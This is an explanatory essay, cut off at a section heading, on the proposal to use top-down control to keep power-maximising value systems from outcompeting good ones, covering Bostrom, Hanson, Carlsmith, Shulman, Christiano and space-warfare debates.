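# Preventing competitive value systems by top-down control: the classic proposal and its costs

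## What the proposal says and where it came from

Competition rewards whatever helps a competitor win, which may have little to do with what makes a life or a society worth having. A group that cares only about its own growth can put everything it owns into growing, while a group that also wants leisure, art or happy children must use some of its resources for them. If the contest lasts long enough, the first group could end up with nearly everything. Writers on the long-term future have worried about this for decades, and their standard answer is top-down control, in which an authority that its subjects cannot escape limits which agents may exist, how far anyone may expand, or which technologies anyone may use. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, whether a person, a firm, a state or a machine.

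The philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarized the proposal in a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025. If some set of values would outcompete good ones and would arise by default, he said, then one must either prevent it from arising or keep it from growing enough to matter. His examples were a ban on creating agents with such values, and enforced limits or outright bans on space colonization, reproduction, technical progress and military build-up. He called this the classic answer and said it was scary.

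A ban on creating certain agents burdens whoever would have created them, while a cap on colonization or invention burdens everyone, including people whose values threaten no one. How much control the proposal requires depends on the circumstances. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast interview of November 2025, Carlsmith said that the difficulty depends on how often the dangerous values would arise by default, and by what mechanism. If nobody powerful holds them yet, an agreement not to create agents who would hold them might be enough. People might also want some of the same controls for reasons unrelated to who wins a competition, such as to prevent the creation of sadistic agents or to restrict a technology that lets anyone destroy everything.

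### Values, competition and advantage

A value system is the set of ends that an agent or group pursues. The term does not cover the agent's skill or the labour that serves those ends, which someone else may do.

Competition is harder to define, and in the July talk Carlsmith listed some of its features instead of defining it. There is something scarce to contend for. Rivals or their strategies get sorted, either through the rivals' planning or through selection. The parties are agents, so two colliding rocks are not competing, even if the bigger one survives. A card game of pure luck does not qualify either. In the cases that concern him most, winning makes later wins easier, because this year's winner has more to compete with next year. Even a one per cent edge per round, compounded over a thousand rounds, multiplies the leader's relative holdings about twenty-thousandfold, so long as the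 edge persists and there is still something left to take.

Whether one agent is more competitive than another depends on the environment. Carlsmith remarked that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. There can also be loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The environment includes laws and customs as well as physical conditions. The fitness function is the rule, set by nature and institutions together, that determines which kinds of agent multiply and gain resources. Since people set part of that rule, they can in principle change it, and much of the literature on control depends on this point.

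A competitive asymmetry is an advantage that one value system has over another because of what it values, with skill and starting resources equal. A preference for large families is one example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points to the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose members oppose birth control and regard many children as a blessing from God. He cites research from 1953 that found the average Hutterite woman had nine children. If their neighbours had the same land, health and farming skill but only two children per couple, the neighbours' numbers would stay about the same. With nine children per couple, the sect would become about ninety times larger in three generations, if every child survived, stayed and married within it. This advantage requires neither malice nor any intent to compete, but it lasts only as long as the values pass to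 the next generation.

The less competitive group may lose by running out of resources and dying out, or it may survive, perhaps as numerous as ever, while its share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom counts this milder outcome as a disaster too, because the group could have done so much with the resources that others reached first.

The extreme case is a power-maximising value system, which treats growth, power or resource use as an end in itself. Several writers, including Carlsmith, call agents with such values "locusts". By the end of the July talk, Carlsmith regretted the word because it presents as vermin the beings whose treatment is in question. In the Forethought interview he added that the label covers a range of agents, who differ in how much they value power for its own sake and how comfortable they are with conflict. Someone would therefore have to decide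 where on that range a rule against "locusts" starts to apply.

### Losing as workers and losing as values

Much public argument about AI concerns jobs, a question easily confused with this one. Carlsmith separates the two by distinguishing labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children while they sleep, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. In most work today the three are closely linked, because people work for ends of their own and largely for their own welfare, but nothing guarantees that this link will last.

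Carlsmith thinks that once AI systems can do every job better than biological humans, humans will be wildly uncompetitive at almost all of them unless someone heavily restricts competition. He softened this a little in the Forethought interview, after an economist had told him how people might still find paid work in a fully automated economy, but he still expected the human share of labour to fall.

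Human values could survive that defeat. Carlsmith sketches a world in which everyone has an AI assistant that protects them and earns money for them to spend on whatever they care about. He finds this world strange and doubts parts of it. But if it works, people keep their influence over what happens even though they have lost out as workers, much as the parents in the example do not need to be able to fight off a burglar.

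The problem also differs from the technical one of alignment, which is to get an AI system to pursue the ends its makers intend. Alignment may take extra time and reduce performance, a burden researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith claims that even if this tax fell to zero, and anyone could give an AI any goal without extra effort or loss of performance, a further tax would remain because of the content of the goals. An AI whose owner forbids it to lie or steal has fewer options than one whose owner permits everything. An owner who wants to build something in a galaxy has a reason to save resources that a power-maximiser would burn to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. Better alignment methods would not remove these handicaps, because both follow from an AI faithfully doing what its owner wants, and the methods would help the power-maximiser just as much.

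The case for control assumes that an agent's values can be separated from the intelligence that serves them. Carlsmith is not sure they can, since a mind able to run an interstellar civilization may not be able to have just any goals. But he thinks critics who deny the separation must also offer another account of minds that works, and he does not have one himself. The separation is best treated as a working assumption, and the case for control is weaker to the extent that the assumption fails.

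### From Hanson to Carlsmith

The idea grew out of the question of which alien civilizations selection would favour. In the 1980s some astronomers supposed it would favour peaceful ones. Michael Papagiannis expected the galaxy to fill with stable, highly ethical societies, because those that could not give up material growth would not survive its limits. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), used formal economics to reach nearly the opposite answer. It predicted that where colonists' values vary and nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed star systems, the frontier ends up with colonists who mainly value staying on the frontier. Hanson added a model in which selection acts on goals as well as methods. He recommended no form of control, and his conclusion left property rights and coordination among colonies to later research.

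In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) treated the prediction as a danger to avert. He discussed the colonization race alongside a broader possibility, that evolution might erode the things people value. He wrote that either process could be difficult or impossible to stop once it had begun, and that the only feasible course might be to keep both from starting. This is already the proposal, though Bostrom did not say who would carry it out or how.

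The account appeared in *The Future of Human Evolution*, which had been circulating in draft since May 2001. Bostrom argued that we can't assume evolution will keep producing good things just because it has produced minds and music. Past success may have been luck. If life failed on almost every planet where it began, observers would exist only on the rare exceptions, and they would still see an unbroken record of progress. Even if the trend has been reliable, it could reverse. Human tastes evolved under conditions that no longer hold. For example, hardly any man tries to father as many children as sperm banks would allow. Because people have not adapted to the selection pressures now acting on them, their present habits are poor evidence of where those pressures lead.

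Bostrom concluded that if the default path leads somewhere bad, there are only two remedies. One is to prevent the dangerous kinds of agent from arising. The other is to change the fitness function so that it favours eudaemonic agents, his term for those that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. He claimed no strong reason for or against assuming that the default path is bad, so the paper argues only about what would be necessary if it were.

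Either remedy needs someone to apply it everywhere. Bostrom had a singleton in mind, which he fully defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A world government could qualify, but so could a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. The note also widened the case for a singleton by adding other jobs to steering evolution, including preventing arms races and stopping the colonization race that Hanson had modelled.

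Carlsmith, whom Forethought describes as working at Anthropic on the character of its AI model Claude, restated the proposal twenty years later but was much less comfortable with it. Besides separating values from labour, he set aside contests that every rival would like to end, since agreement can in principle end those. Control is for rivals who want the contest itself and so have nothing to gain from a truce. He also made the drawbacks of control central to the discussion, while the 2004 paper had left them to a caution on its last page.

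The circle of people involved is small. Hanson and Bostrom thank each other in their acknowledgements, and Carlsmith traces the worry largely to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked. Carlsmith also hears the same worry in older complaints about capitalism, so it is not confined to this group. Still, the same answer recurring between Bostrom's 2002 paper and Carlsmith's 2025 talk is weaker evidence for it than if strangers had reached it independently.

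### Too little control and too much

Carlsmith places the proposal within a wider tension in thinking about the future, between the danger of leaving too many agents free to do as they like and the danger of giving anyone the power to stop them. *Existential Risks* listed disasters of both kinds early on, including the erosion of values by competition and a misguided or repressive world government, secure against revolt, that permanently blocks most of what humanity might have become.

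If control is too weak or has gaps, the values it was meant to keep out win anyway, and they may win sooner because everyone who obeyed the rules was holding back. Control strong enough to succeed means that some authority can decide who may exist, who may grow and what anyone may invent. A tyrant could use those powers, and so could a timid government that forbids whatever it does not understand. Carlsmith is nearly as troubled by the timid government as by the tyrant, since people have learned much of what they know through open and unplanned competition. In the Forethought interview he argued for a middle course and admitted that society has not settled on what that course is.

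Trial and error may not work here, because a mistake in either direction could be permanent. A colonization race might be impossible to stop once it began. Bostrom noted that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever if surveillance and mind-control technology let it prevent every internal challenge. The fear of a runaway competitor is a reason to act early, but acting early means setting up a power that perhaps nobody can remove, before anybody knows whether the competitor would ever have appeared.

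## When good values lose a competition

Not every harmful competition calls for top-down control. In a negative-sum competition, every participant ends up worse off than under some agreement that was open to all of them. Arms races are the usual example. Two rival states each build a large arsenal because they fear the other's, though both would rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. A truce would benefit both, so the obstacles are practical, such as checking that the other side has disarmed and trusting it to stay disarmed. Carlsmith is optimistic that agreement can prevent many such competitions, and he mentions the common hope that better technology will make promises more credible.

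A truce fails when one side likes doing what the other side fears. A power-maximiser that enjoys building weapons has no use for the savings from a truce, and it will not hold back because its neighbours do.

A small model from an online debate about space colonization shows the difference. Two parties each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each can burn some of what it owns to speed up its colonists, and its share of the new galaxy equals its share of everything burned. If each wants to own as much as possible across both galaxies, each does best by burning half of its holdings. They then split the new galaxy evenly, as they would have if each had burned almost nothing. Each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy, whereas an agreement not to race would have left each with a whole one.

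Suppose one party, a power-maximiser, wants only the new galaxy and places no value on what it already holds, so it burns everything. The other party's best reply is to burn about two fifths of its holdings, which wins it only 29 per cent of the new galaxy. The power-maximiser would accept 71 per cent without a race, so the two could still strike a deal that let the other party keep its fuel, but the split would be just as unequal. If the power-maximiser values the burning itself, as Carlsmith imagines, the two have nothing to bargain over.

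If everyone dislikes the race, an authority only has to enforce a bargain that its subjects already want. But it has to force any party that likes the race to stop, so the case for the harsher kinds of control depends on how large an advantage such parties would have.

### Minds that compete themselves away

Bostrom described two ways in which competition could eliminate what matters, even if no one sets out to maximise power. Both involve uploads, which are minds copied from scanned brains onto computers. In the scenario he called the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that rarely does arithmetic drops the ability and rents it from a specialist firm. Later it hires a language module to speak for it, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life. Modules that follow a common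 standard work together better, so there is pressure to standardize. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and slowly lose ground to the rest.

The result could be a rich society, full of structures more intricate than anything alive today, in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom feared that unconscious machines would replace humans, leaving nobody to enjoy the wealth. He did not object to machines replacing biological humans as such, since he thought a mind on silicon could matter just as much. He granted that the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind, if its parts have to be fitted to one another. But human minds evolved under the limits of neurons, which nobody can copy at will or link between brains at high speed, and the best design may be different without those limits.

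In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives but few experiences worth having remain. People value humour, games, love and art partly because a taste for them helped their ancestors. If future competition rewards unbroken drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, the agents who do that work will prosper.

People today can afford inefficient pleasures because the economy has long grown faster than the population. Uploads could end that. Copies need no childhood, so the number of uploads might double within days, faster than any economy could grow. Even if civilization expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the rate at which it gained resources would grow only with the square of time, while unchecked copying would increase the population exponentially. Unless society limited reproduction, average income would fall towards subsistence,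 where spending on a costly hobby could leave someone without enough to survive.

Wasteful behaviour can sometimes be an advantage. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and perhaps art and play would survive among uploads for a similar reason. Bostrom doubted this because many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads may not need, and because auditors might inspect a mind directly, much as a bank looks at an applicant's statements rather than their watch. He also noted that a display can use up resources without being worth anything, citing the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

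These arguments show that the two futures are possible, which is all Bostrom intended, but not how likely they are. The arguments also don't fit neatly under either negative-sum competition or asymmetry. Uploads have a reason to agree on limits if nearly all of them would prefer to keep their minds whole and outsource only because their rivals do, but not if they don't mind what they lose.

Whether the losers die out or merely hold a shrinking share depends heavily on property rights. Bostrom observed that if someone strictly enforced those rights, eudaemonic agents might keep what they already owned and miss out only on what nobody yet owned. They could then pay for their own art and leisure. He gave three reasons to doubt that this would solve the problem. Powerful rivals could rob them, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Some eudaemonic agents, or their offspring,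 might lose their values, which would matter over a long enough time unless at least as many agents converted the other way. And people who all want such agents to exist in the far future may each leave it to others to pay. An agreement to contribute would fix this last, negative-sum failure, but not the other two.

The less efficient side could survive even an open war over resources. Among plants and animals, the better competitor for a niche usually displaces the worse one, but plants and animals cannot negotiate. Bostrom expected alliances to include both eudaemonic agents and others, since there is no reason for the two groups to fight on opposite sides. If advanced minds could make permanent commitments and prove they had done so, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place in the winning coalition and be safe from then on. He called this a costly and risky detour, and it would leave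 many eudaemonic agents outside the coalition.

### How a race selects for racers

Carlsmith cites Hanson's colonization race as a standard case of negative-sum competition. The race is negative-sum at the start, but it may not stay that way, because it favours colonists who want it to continue.

In Hanson's model, space is a near-empty desert with a few oases, such as stars. A colony lands at an oasis, grows for a while, and launches probes towards other oases, where the cycle repeats. If each generation covers a distance x and takes time T from one landing to the next, including growth, flight and stopping, the line of colonies advances at an average speed of x/T. If a colony launches N probes and one in A survives the trip, it can expect to plant G = N/A successor colonies. A colony that waits longer at an oasis can launch more probes, but a smaller share of probes survives a longer flight.

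A line with G below one dies out. A line with G above one multiplies, but it could advance faster by giving up some of that growth. Suppose each colony waits 100 years, then launches 1,000 probes at half the speed of light towards a star 10 light years away, and one in 500 survives. Each colony plants two successors (G = 2), and the line advances 10 light years every 120 years, ignoring the time spent stopping. A rival line launches after 90 years, when each colony has built only 500 probes. Each colony plants one successor (G = 1), but the line advances 10 light years every 110 years. After 12,000 years the rival is about 90 light years ahead, and every oasis at the front belongs to it.

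Since some colony can always make this trade, the colonies at the very front end up being those that maximise x/T subject to G ≥ 1. At that maximum G is exactly one, so on average only one of the probes a colony launches founds another colony. The competition can therefore waste a great many resources. If the danger is the same along every stretch of the route and only one probe in a trillion gets through, Hanson's formulas imply that a colony would use up to a million times the resources per probe to halve the danger.

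The colonists in the model choose when to leave and where to go, so selection acts on what they want as well as on how they travel. Those who would rather settle down fall behind the front, where the good oases are already taken. After enough generations, the colonists at the front care mainly about staying at the front. An agreement to slow down might have appealed to their ancestors, but it would offer these colonists nothing. If Hanson is right, a race that an agreement could have stopped at the outset becomes an asymmetry, and agreement is no longer possible.

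The model's result holds only if colonists' values vary or change enough for selection to operate, and colonies are free to act on those values. Technology must also have stopped improving, nothing can travel faster than light, and the wave must have travelled long enough for the sorting to finish. Most importantly, there must be no enforced property rights in unclaimed systems, so that whichever probe lands first keeps the oasis. Hanson assumed this because he found it hard to see how anyone could police probes flying at a large fraction of the speed of light. If settlers could hold secure title to a star before reaching it, they would gain nothing by getting there first, and selection would stop rewarding speed.

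Hanson returned to the subject in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), where he put at least a 5 per cent chance on his assumptions fitting at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants a million years from now. The chapter also softened the 1998 paper's prediction that the wave would leave behind a burnt-over region with few inhabitants, all hurrying to catch up. Hanson pointed out that a line can stay competitive even if a few of its colonists, at oases far behind the front, stop trying to catch up and settle there. Competition selects against this only weakly, because it weakens the front so little. If these stragglers develop their oases and spread to empty ones nearby, the region soon fills up, and they keep it because the first to develop an oasis can hold it.

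What happens across most of settled space would then depend on what the stragglers are like. Hanson thought this could be somewhat arbitrary, since we can infer little about them from selection at the front. An arbitrary outcome would be better for good values than a wasteland, but it still would not be a good one. The stragglers would also descend from people whom the race had been selecting for a very long time.

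### Expand first, enjoy later

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that good values are almost no handicap. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians copy the Locusts by expanding at almost top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then use what they hold to support the lives they value.

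To do this, their probes must carry instructions about what to do later. Any probe that can cross space and build copies of itself already needs an AI, star maps and a vast technical library. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to the data. The data may be a small part of the probe's mass, so he suggested that the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the differences chance would make.

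In an infinite universe, a civilization that was faster by even a trillionth would eventually get around a slower one and take everything beyond it. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, and Shulman put the reachable ones within a few billion light years. If the slower civilization starts 10 light years ahead, the faster one catches up after roughly 10 light years divided by the fractional difference in speed. For a trillionth, that is 10 trillion light years, hundreds of times farther than any probe could ever go.

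The same calculation gives a very different result for a larger handicap. Carlsmith's power-maximisers burn a galaxy to reach the next one perhaps 1 per cent faster. A 1 per cent difference outweighs a 10-light-year head start after only 1,000 light years, about a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way. Shulman's result therefore holds only if good colonists match any burning that actually increases speed, and he accepted that they would. Early on, when a faster probe can still claim many galaxies, burning some resources increases the total that ends up supporting good lives. As space fills up, there is less left to win, so the Eudaimonians would stop and leave the last systems they reached unburned.

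On this account, good values compete successfully with the Locusts, but the race still causes some waste that no treaty with them can prevent. If the two sides start out equal, the Locusts also get half the reachable universe. Shulman noted that even a split without any waste could be only half as good as having no Locusts.

Hanson replied in the comments that the plan could work for competitors who controlled a large part of the early frontier, if they were patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else and to use an oasis only once it had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He wrote that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. The next commenter answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Shulman had already argued that redundant copies and error-correcting codes would make accidental mutation far rarer in machines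 than in animals.

However, copying errors are only part of the danger. A probe that learns, repairs itself and redesigns its successors for billions of years could end up with different aims even if every file were copied correctly. Shulman's estimate doesn't include the resources needed to prevent that. The figure of one trillionth is a guess about the weight of a payload, and it is most convincing if keeping one's values takes little more than storing them.

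Another commenter doubted that anyone would bother to build probes to create happiness, since probes that only reproduce are simpler and the builders would gain nothing personally from either. Shulman answered that sending out the first probes would take a huge mobilization, and that a plan to fill the universe with Locusts would attract little support. Probes designed to provide defence, knowledge or things people value would find backers more easily. If so, power-maximisers may find it harder to get started than to stay ahead, although this does not protect against values that arise by selection after the launch.

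### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's plan is an instance of a more general claim. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano supposed that humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI, whose aims conflict with theirs, controls the other 1 per cent. If the humans split into 99 groups with 1 per cent each, and every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI. Together, humans would keep 99 per cent of the influence over the future. Christiano credited this argument to Jessica Taylor. It assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group with similar resources has an equivalent one.

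The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method, so both would win, which is impossible. Outside such games, the claim is an assumption that may not hold, and Christiano himself described many ways it could fail. Even if it holds, it implies only that good values will keep their share, so a group that starts with 1 per cent ends with 1 per cent.

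The assumption is most plausible when rivals want the same means and differ only over how to use them afterwards. Carlsmith's example sets a utilitarian against a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. Both gather resources, plan, and fight or bargain in the same way, and they differ only at the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. Both also dislike burning a galaxy for a slight gain in speed, so they could agree not to. The assumption is less plausible when one rival is a power-maximiser that enjoys the burning, because it lacks that reason to agree.

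Moral limits, such as a refusal to lie or steal, can also stop good agents from copying the most competitive strategy. Carlsmith listed several other obstacles, including that the strategy itself might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, so that good agents who copied it would lose what they were competing for. He also pointed out that the success of liberal economies and governments, which often reassures people, covers only about a century and few of the possible political arrangements, so a less congenial system might be stronger.

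Good agents may also have dependants. A civilization that cares about fragile biological humans has to protect them, which gives an enemy something to threaten. A rival without such attachments doesn't have this weakness.

Value drift, the unintended change of an agent's values over time, creates another asymmetry. An agent that cares what its successors value must check every new design and every copy before releasing it. A rival content for any successor to hold power can skip the checks, experiment freely and spread faster. This matters for the plan to expand first and enjoy later, which may require good agents to preserve their intentions through about as much change as Earth has seen in its whole history. A reckless agent can also fail to get what it wanted if its descendants' values change. But the question here is who ends up with the resources, and agents that never cared whether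 their values survived don't see this as a loss.

Some values may be easier to talk people into than others. Agents who reflect less may also act sooner, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. A commenter under Carlsmith's talk gave the example of launching the first interstellar probes, where anyone who stops to think about what to send, or what safeguards to attach, may find that others have already launched theirs.

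Threats are another problem, which a critic of the assumption illustrated with a short game in the online debate that produced the two-galaxy model. Two rivals, one careful and one selfish, take turns deciding whether to press a button, and the careful one goes first. Whoever presses it has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both. If neither presses, each has an even chance of winning. Both rate their own victory at 3 and ruin at 0. The selfish rival also rates the other's victory at 0, but the careful one rates it at 2 because it prefers a world run by someone else to no world.

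If the careful player passes, the selfish one will press, since 60 per cent is better than 50. The careful player can foresee this, so pressing first is worth 1.8 to it on average, passing is worth 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2. It therefore surrenders, and the selfish player gets everything without either of them pressing the button. The careful player could copy every move its rival makes and still lose, because it minds the ruin more. Christiano's symmetry argument relies on one side's loss always being the other's gain, which is no longer true when both sides can be ruined.

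How much weight this list deserves depends partly on which rival is chosen for the comparison. Carlsmith admitted in answer to a question that choosing the rival is a little like cheating, since some possible value systems will surely have an advantage over one's own. A particular bad value system may also have moral constraints, or its own weak humans to protect, and then those asymmetries cancel. The worry becomes practical only if competition or human choice would actually produce the rivals that have an advantage. This gave him some hope, but he also saw a steady pull towards such rivals, because an agent may gain a slight advantage each time it comes to value power for its own sake.

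### Whether settled space is easy to defend

A race for unclaimed systems ends when the systems run out. What happens next depends on whether holding resources takes far less than seizing them, a condition called defence dominance. If so, a civilization can set aside a little for protection and use the rest for whatever it values. Otherwise, good agents must keep up an arms race against rivals who like weapons, perhaps until nothing is left for anything else.

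Carlsmith said in his talk that people keep telling him confidently that space warfare favours the defender, and that their confidence surprises him. A commenter who shared this view put the probability at perhaps 80 per cent, and inferred that leaving power-maximisers entirely alone might lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. The commenter reasoned that places in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever settles first can stay reasonably safe with few resources unless an attacker uses far more.

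The step from 80 per cent to 20 is rough, because it counts an easily attacked universe as a total loss and a well-defended one as no loss at all. Bostrom's mixed alliances suggest that some good agents might survive in an easily attacked universe, and even in a well-defended one the power-maximisers would keep whatever they settled first. If they took a tenth of everything in the defence-dominant case, the expected loss would rise to 28 per cent. In the same comment, the commenter called for serious precautions for worlds where defence fails, and for as long as nobody knows which kind of world this is. The estimate mainly implies that good values would keep most of the future in most cases, but a fifth of everything is still a very large loss if a small amount of control could prevent it.

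The physical argument for defence starts from the fact that an attacker who wants to capture a galaxy has to stop when it gets there. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that an invasion fleet can get its speed from installations at home but cannot count on finding any at its destination to slow it down. It must carry fuel for braking, and more fuel to slow down that fuel, so the load grows very quickly with speed. A projectile that only has to hit something doesn't need to brake. This fits Hanson's 2008 assumption that developed oases would take few resources to defend against conquest, though long-range weapons might destroy them without using too many resources.

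Destruction brings an attacker no resources, so it appeals less to anyone who wants to own things. It may still appeal to someone making threats, and the risk of it changes what defenders can build. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk noted that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets because they are too large to dodge attacks. If so, their owners would have to build something safer and less productive, losing output in addition to spending money on a few weapons.

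*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics critique of Beren Millidge's essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, allows that Millidge's conclusion may be right but rejects several of the steps towards it. For instance, Millidge proposes taking refuge behind a giant black hole, which is supposed to block incoming fire, but the hole's gravity would focus light there. Other defences seem more promising, such as spreading a civilization over billions of small habitats on random orbits, none of them worth the resources a shot would take, or using lasers to push an incoming projectile off course.

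Timing is a weakness of the laser defence. A projectile moving at nine tenths of the speed of light covers the last light hour in about 4,000 seconds, which the critique gives as the time available to hit it. But light from that distance takes 3,600 seconds to arrive, so a defender relying on telescopes at home would see the projectile there only about 400 seconds before impact. To use the whole window, the defender would need sensors much farther out to send warning ahead, and the defence would therefore have to include monitoring a large volume of space.

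The most serious exceptions are weapons whose destruction spreads far beyond their target. The commenter who gave the 80 per cent estimate also worried that agents could blow up stars at will or collapse large bodies into black holes. The extreme case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads outwards at close to the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The commenter put the chance that some agent could trigger it at around 40 per cent, but left it out of the definition of defence dominance because nobody gains resources by it. Someone else objected that it is odd to call space safe for defenders if any small group could destroy all of it. On the commenter's figures, defence dominance could hold and good values could still lose everything to a single reckless or malicious agent with no competitive advantage.

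Even without such weapons, strong defences protect whoever is behind them. If power-maximisers settled a region first, or if a distant colony began to create suffering on a vast scale, driving them out would take too many resources. A commenter made this point in arguing that even a universe where defenders have the advantage might need very competent government, since no later war could undo a bad settlement.

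## Controlling which agents exist and which prosper

A bad settlement may be impossible to dislodge later, so control would have to act earlier, either on which agents come into existence or on how fast each kind grows. Bostrom considered both in 2004. He thought the first could not work by itself and put most of his hope in the second. Both require someone to tell the dangerous agents from the rest, a problem his paper barely discusses.

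### Stopping dangerous types from arising

Copying errors are the easiest source of new types to prevent. An upload can check several times that a copy matches the original before running it. The builders of self-copying machines can encrypt the control systems so that almost any random change destroys a machine instead of altering its aims. Biological parents could screen embryos for unwanted mutations, or use cloning to avoid the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Bostrom thought it quite plausible that advanced beings could stop unwanted mutations with such methods.

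But new types can also arise when every copy is perfect. Uploads that trade mental modules may create combinations that behave unexpectedly, and a new or enlarged mental capacity can have similar effects. People also change as they grow up, learn and meet new ideas, so someone with ordinary tastes may come to care only about multiplying. To prevent all this, an authority might have to ban personal experimentation and enhancement, as well as any reorganization of society. Bostrom called the result a fossilized world and thought it undesirable in itself.

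Prevention also comes too late if some people already have the dangerous preferences. Bostrom was sure that at least a few people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make many copies, and give up leisure or parts of their minds if that helped them multiply. They would have to disappear from the population, and he saw no practical and ethical way for this to happen. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks an agreement not to create such agents might be enough if nobody powerful holds the values yet. The disagreement is about whether a few powerless people matter. They do if they can copy themselves freely, because even a tiny group eventually outnumbers everyone else if it multiplies faster. They matter much less if the second remedy, limiting how fast they multiply, is also in place.

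Bostrom called prevention a "non-starter" as the only safeguard. He still saw a supporting role for it when it takes fairly few resources, is ethically acceptable and targets a clear and specific harm. His example was a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

### Changing what pays

The second remedy lets dangerous types exist but takes away their advantage. Bostrom rejected the idea that this meant helping the weak and unfit, because who counts as strong depends partly on society's rules. He wanted society to set some of those rules deliberately, so that eudaemonic agents keep at least one niche where they outcompete everyone else.

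The crudest rule would be a ban on outsourcing, in which the uploads in Bostrom's first scenario gradually hire outside modules to do their thinking. A ban would be costly, because the scenario assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that stay whole. For example, with a 30 per cent tax, an upload would still rent an arithmetic module that does the work at half the cost, but it would keep its own language ability if renting one would save only a tenth. Society would keep the most valuable uses of outsourcing, and the government could raise the rate until eudaemonic minds thrived. The paper also mentions limits on what non-eudaemonic agents may own, and bans on creating the most dangerous types.

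A tax on outsourcing would not prevent the scenario of endless drudgery. An upload that keeps its mind whole and never rests would pay no tax, so the government would need another rule for that. Each rule blocks one way of gaining an advantage, and competitors can then switch to another that isn't taxed.

A small experiment shows how quickly new rules can work and how they can go wrong. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of twenty AI agents solve arithmetic problems for pay. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using rewritten copies of the most profitable agents' instructions. Nobody told the agents how the market paid them.

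One market fined wrong answers, and over 25 rounds accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. The other charged agents for each token, or fragment of text, that they wrote. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, but accuracy also fell, from 37 to 10 per cent, although the rules did not reward wrong answers. In a comparison group that lost agents at random, accuracy did not fall. The charge reduced accuracy because agents that wrote less did less of the working, and researchers already knew that models calculate better when they write out their steps. Selection changed the agents' instructions, not the values of the underlying model. A government that taxed outsourcing would be discouraging one trait without knowing which other traits would change with it.

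Bostrom did not want the rules to favour eudaemonic agents in every niche, since that would amount to eliminating all other agents. Humans benefit from many species that pose no threat to them, and advanced minds might benefit in the same way from agents that have no inner life. On his view, the total amount that eudaemonic agents own matters, not their share, so only agents that reduce what eudaemonic agents can have are a hazard. If robots without feelings came to own half of everything but tripled the size of the economy, everyone else would own one and a half times as much as before.

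This would leave most agents alone, but the regulator would have the difficult task of predicting an agent's effect on everyone else's holdings over a very long time. The robots in the example would be a benefit while the economy had room to grow. Once the resources ran out, they could keep growing faster than everyone else only by taking what others had.

### Why a free market may not be enough

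Bostrom doubted that people who value eudaemonic lives could be left to pay for them without a subsidy, because of theft, drifting values and free riding, the three failures already described. A possible objection is that governments do not usually tax investment just to get people to enjoy their money now. If individuals can decide when to save and when to spend, perhaps they can also decide how much efficiency to give up for a life worth living.

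Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but he expected the less productive side to lose more than it gained. He suggested a partial remedy for drifting values, which he called a safety pact. Before an agent alters its own mind, it gives someone it trusts the power to reverse the change if the agent would not have approved of the result beforehand. An upload could give this power to a copy of itself. The pact protects against a single bad upgrade but helps less against slow change over many generations, because the overseers may change too.

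Some of these failures could be addressed without taxing a dangerous type. Better policing would reduce theft. A compulsory conservation fund for eudaemonic life would stop people from leaving the cost to others, and its managers would only have to decide whom to support, without judging who is dangerous. The case for taxing power-maximisers in particular is that they grow faster, and even a small difference in growth compounds.

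### A tax on faster growth

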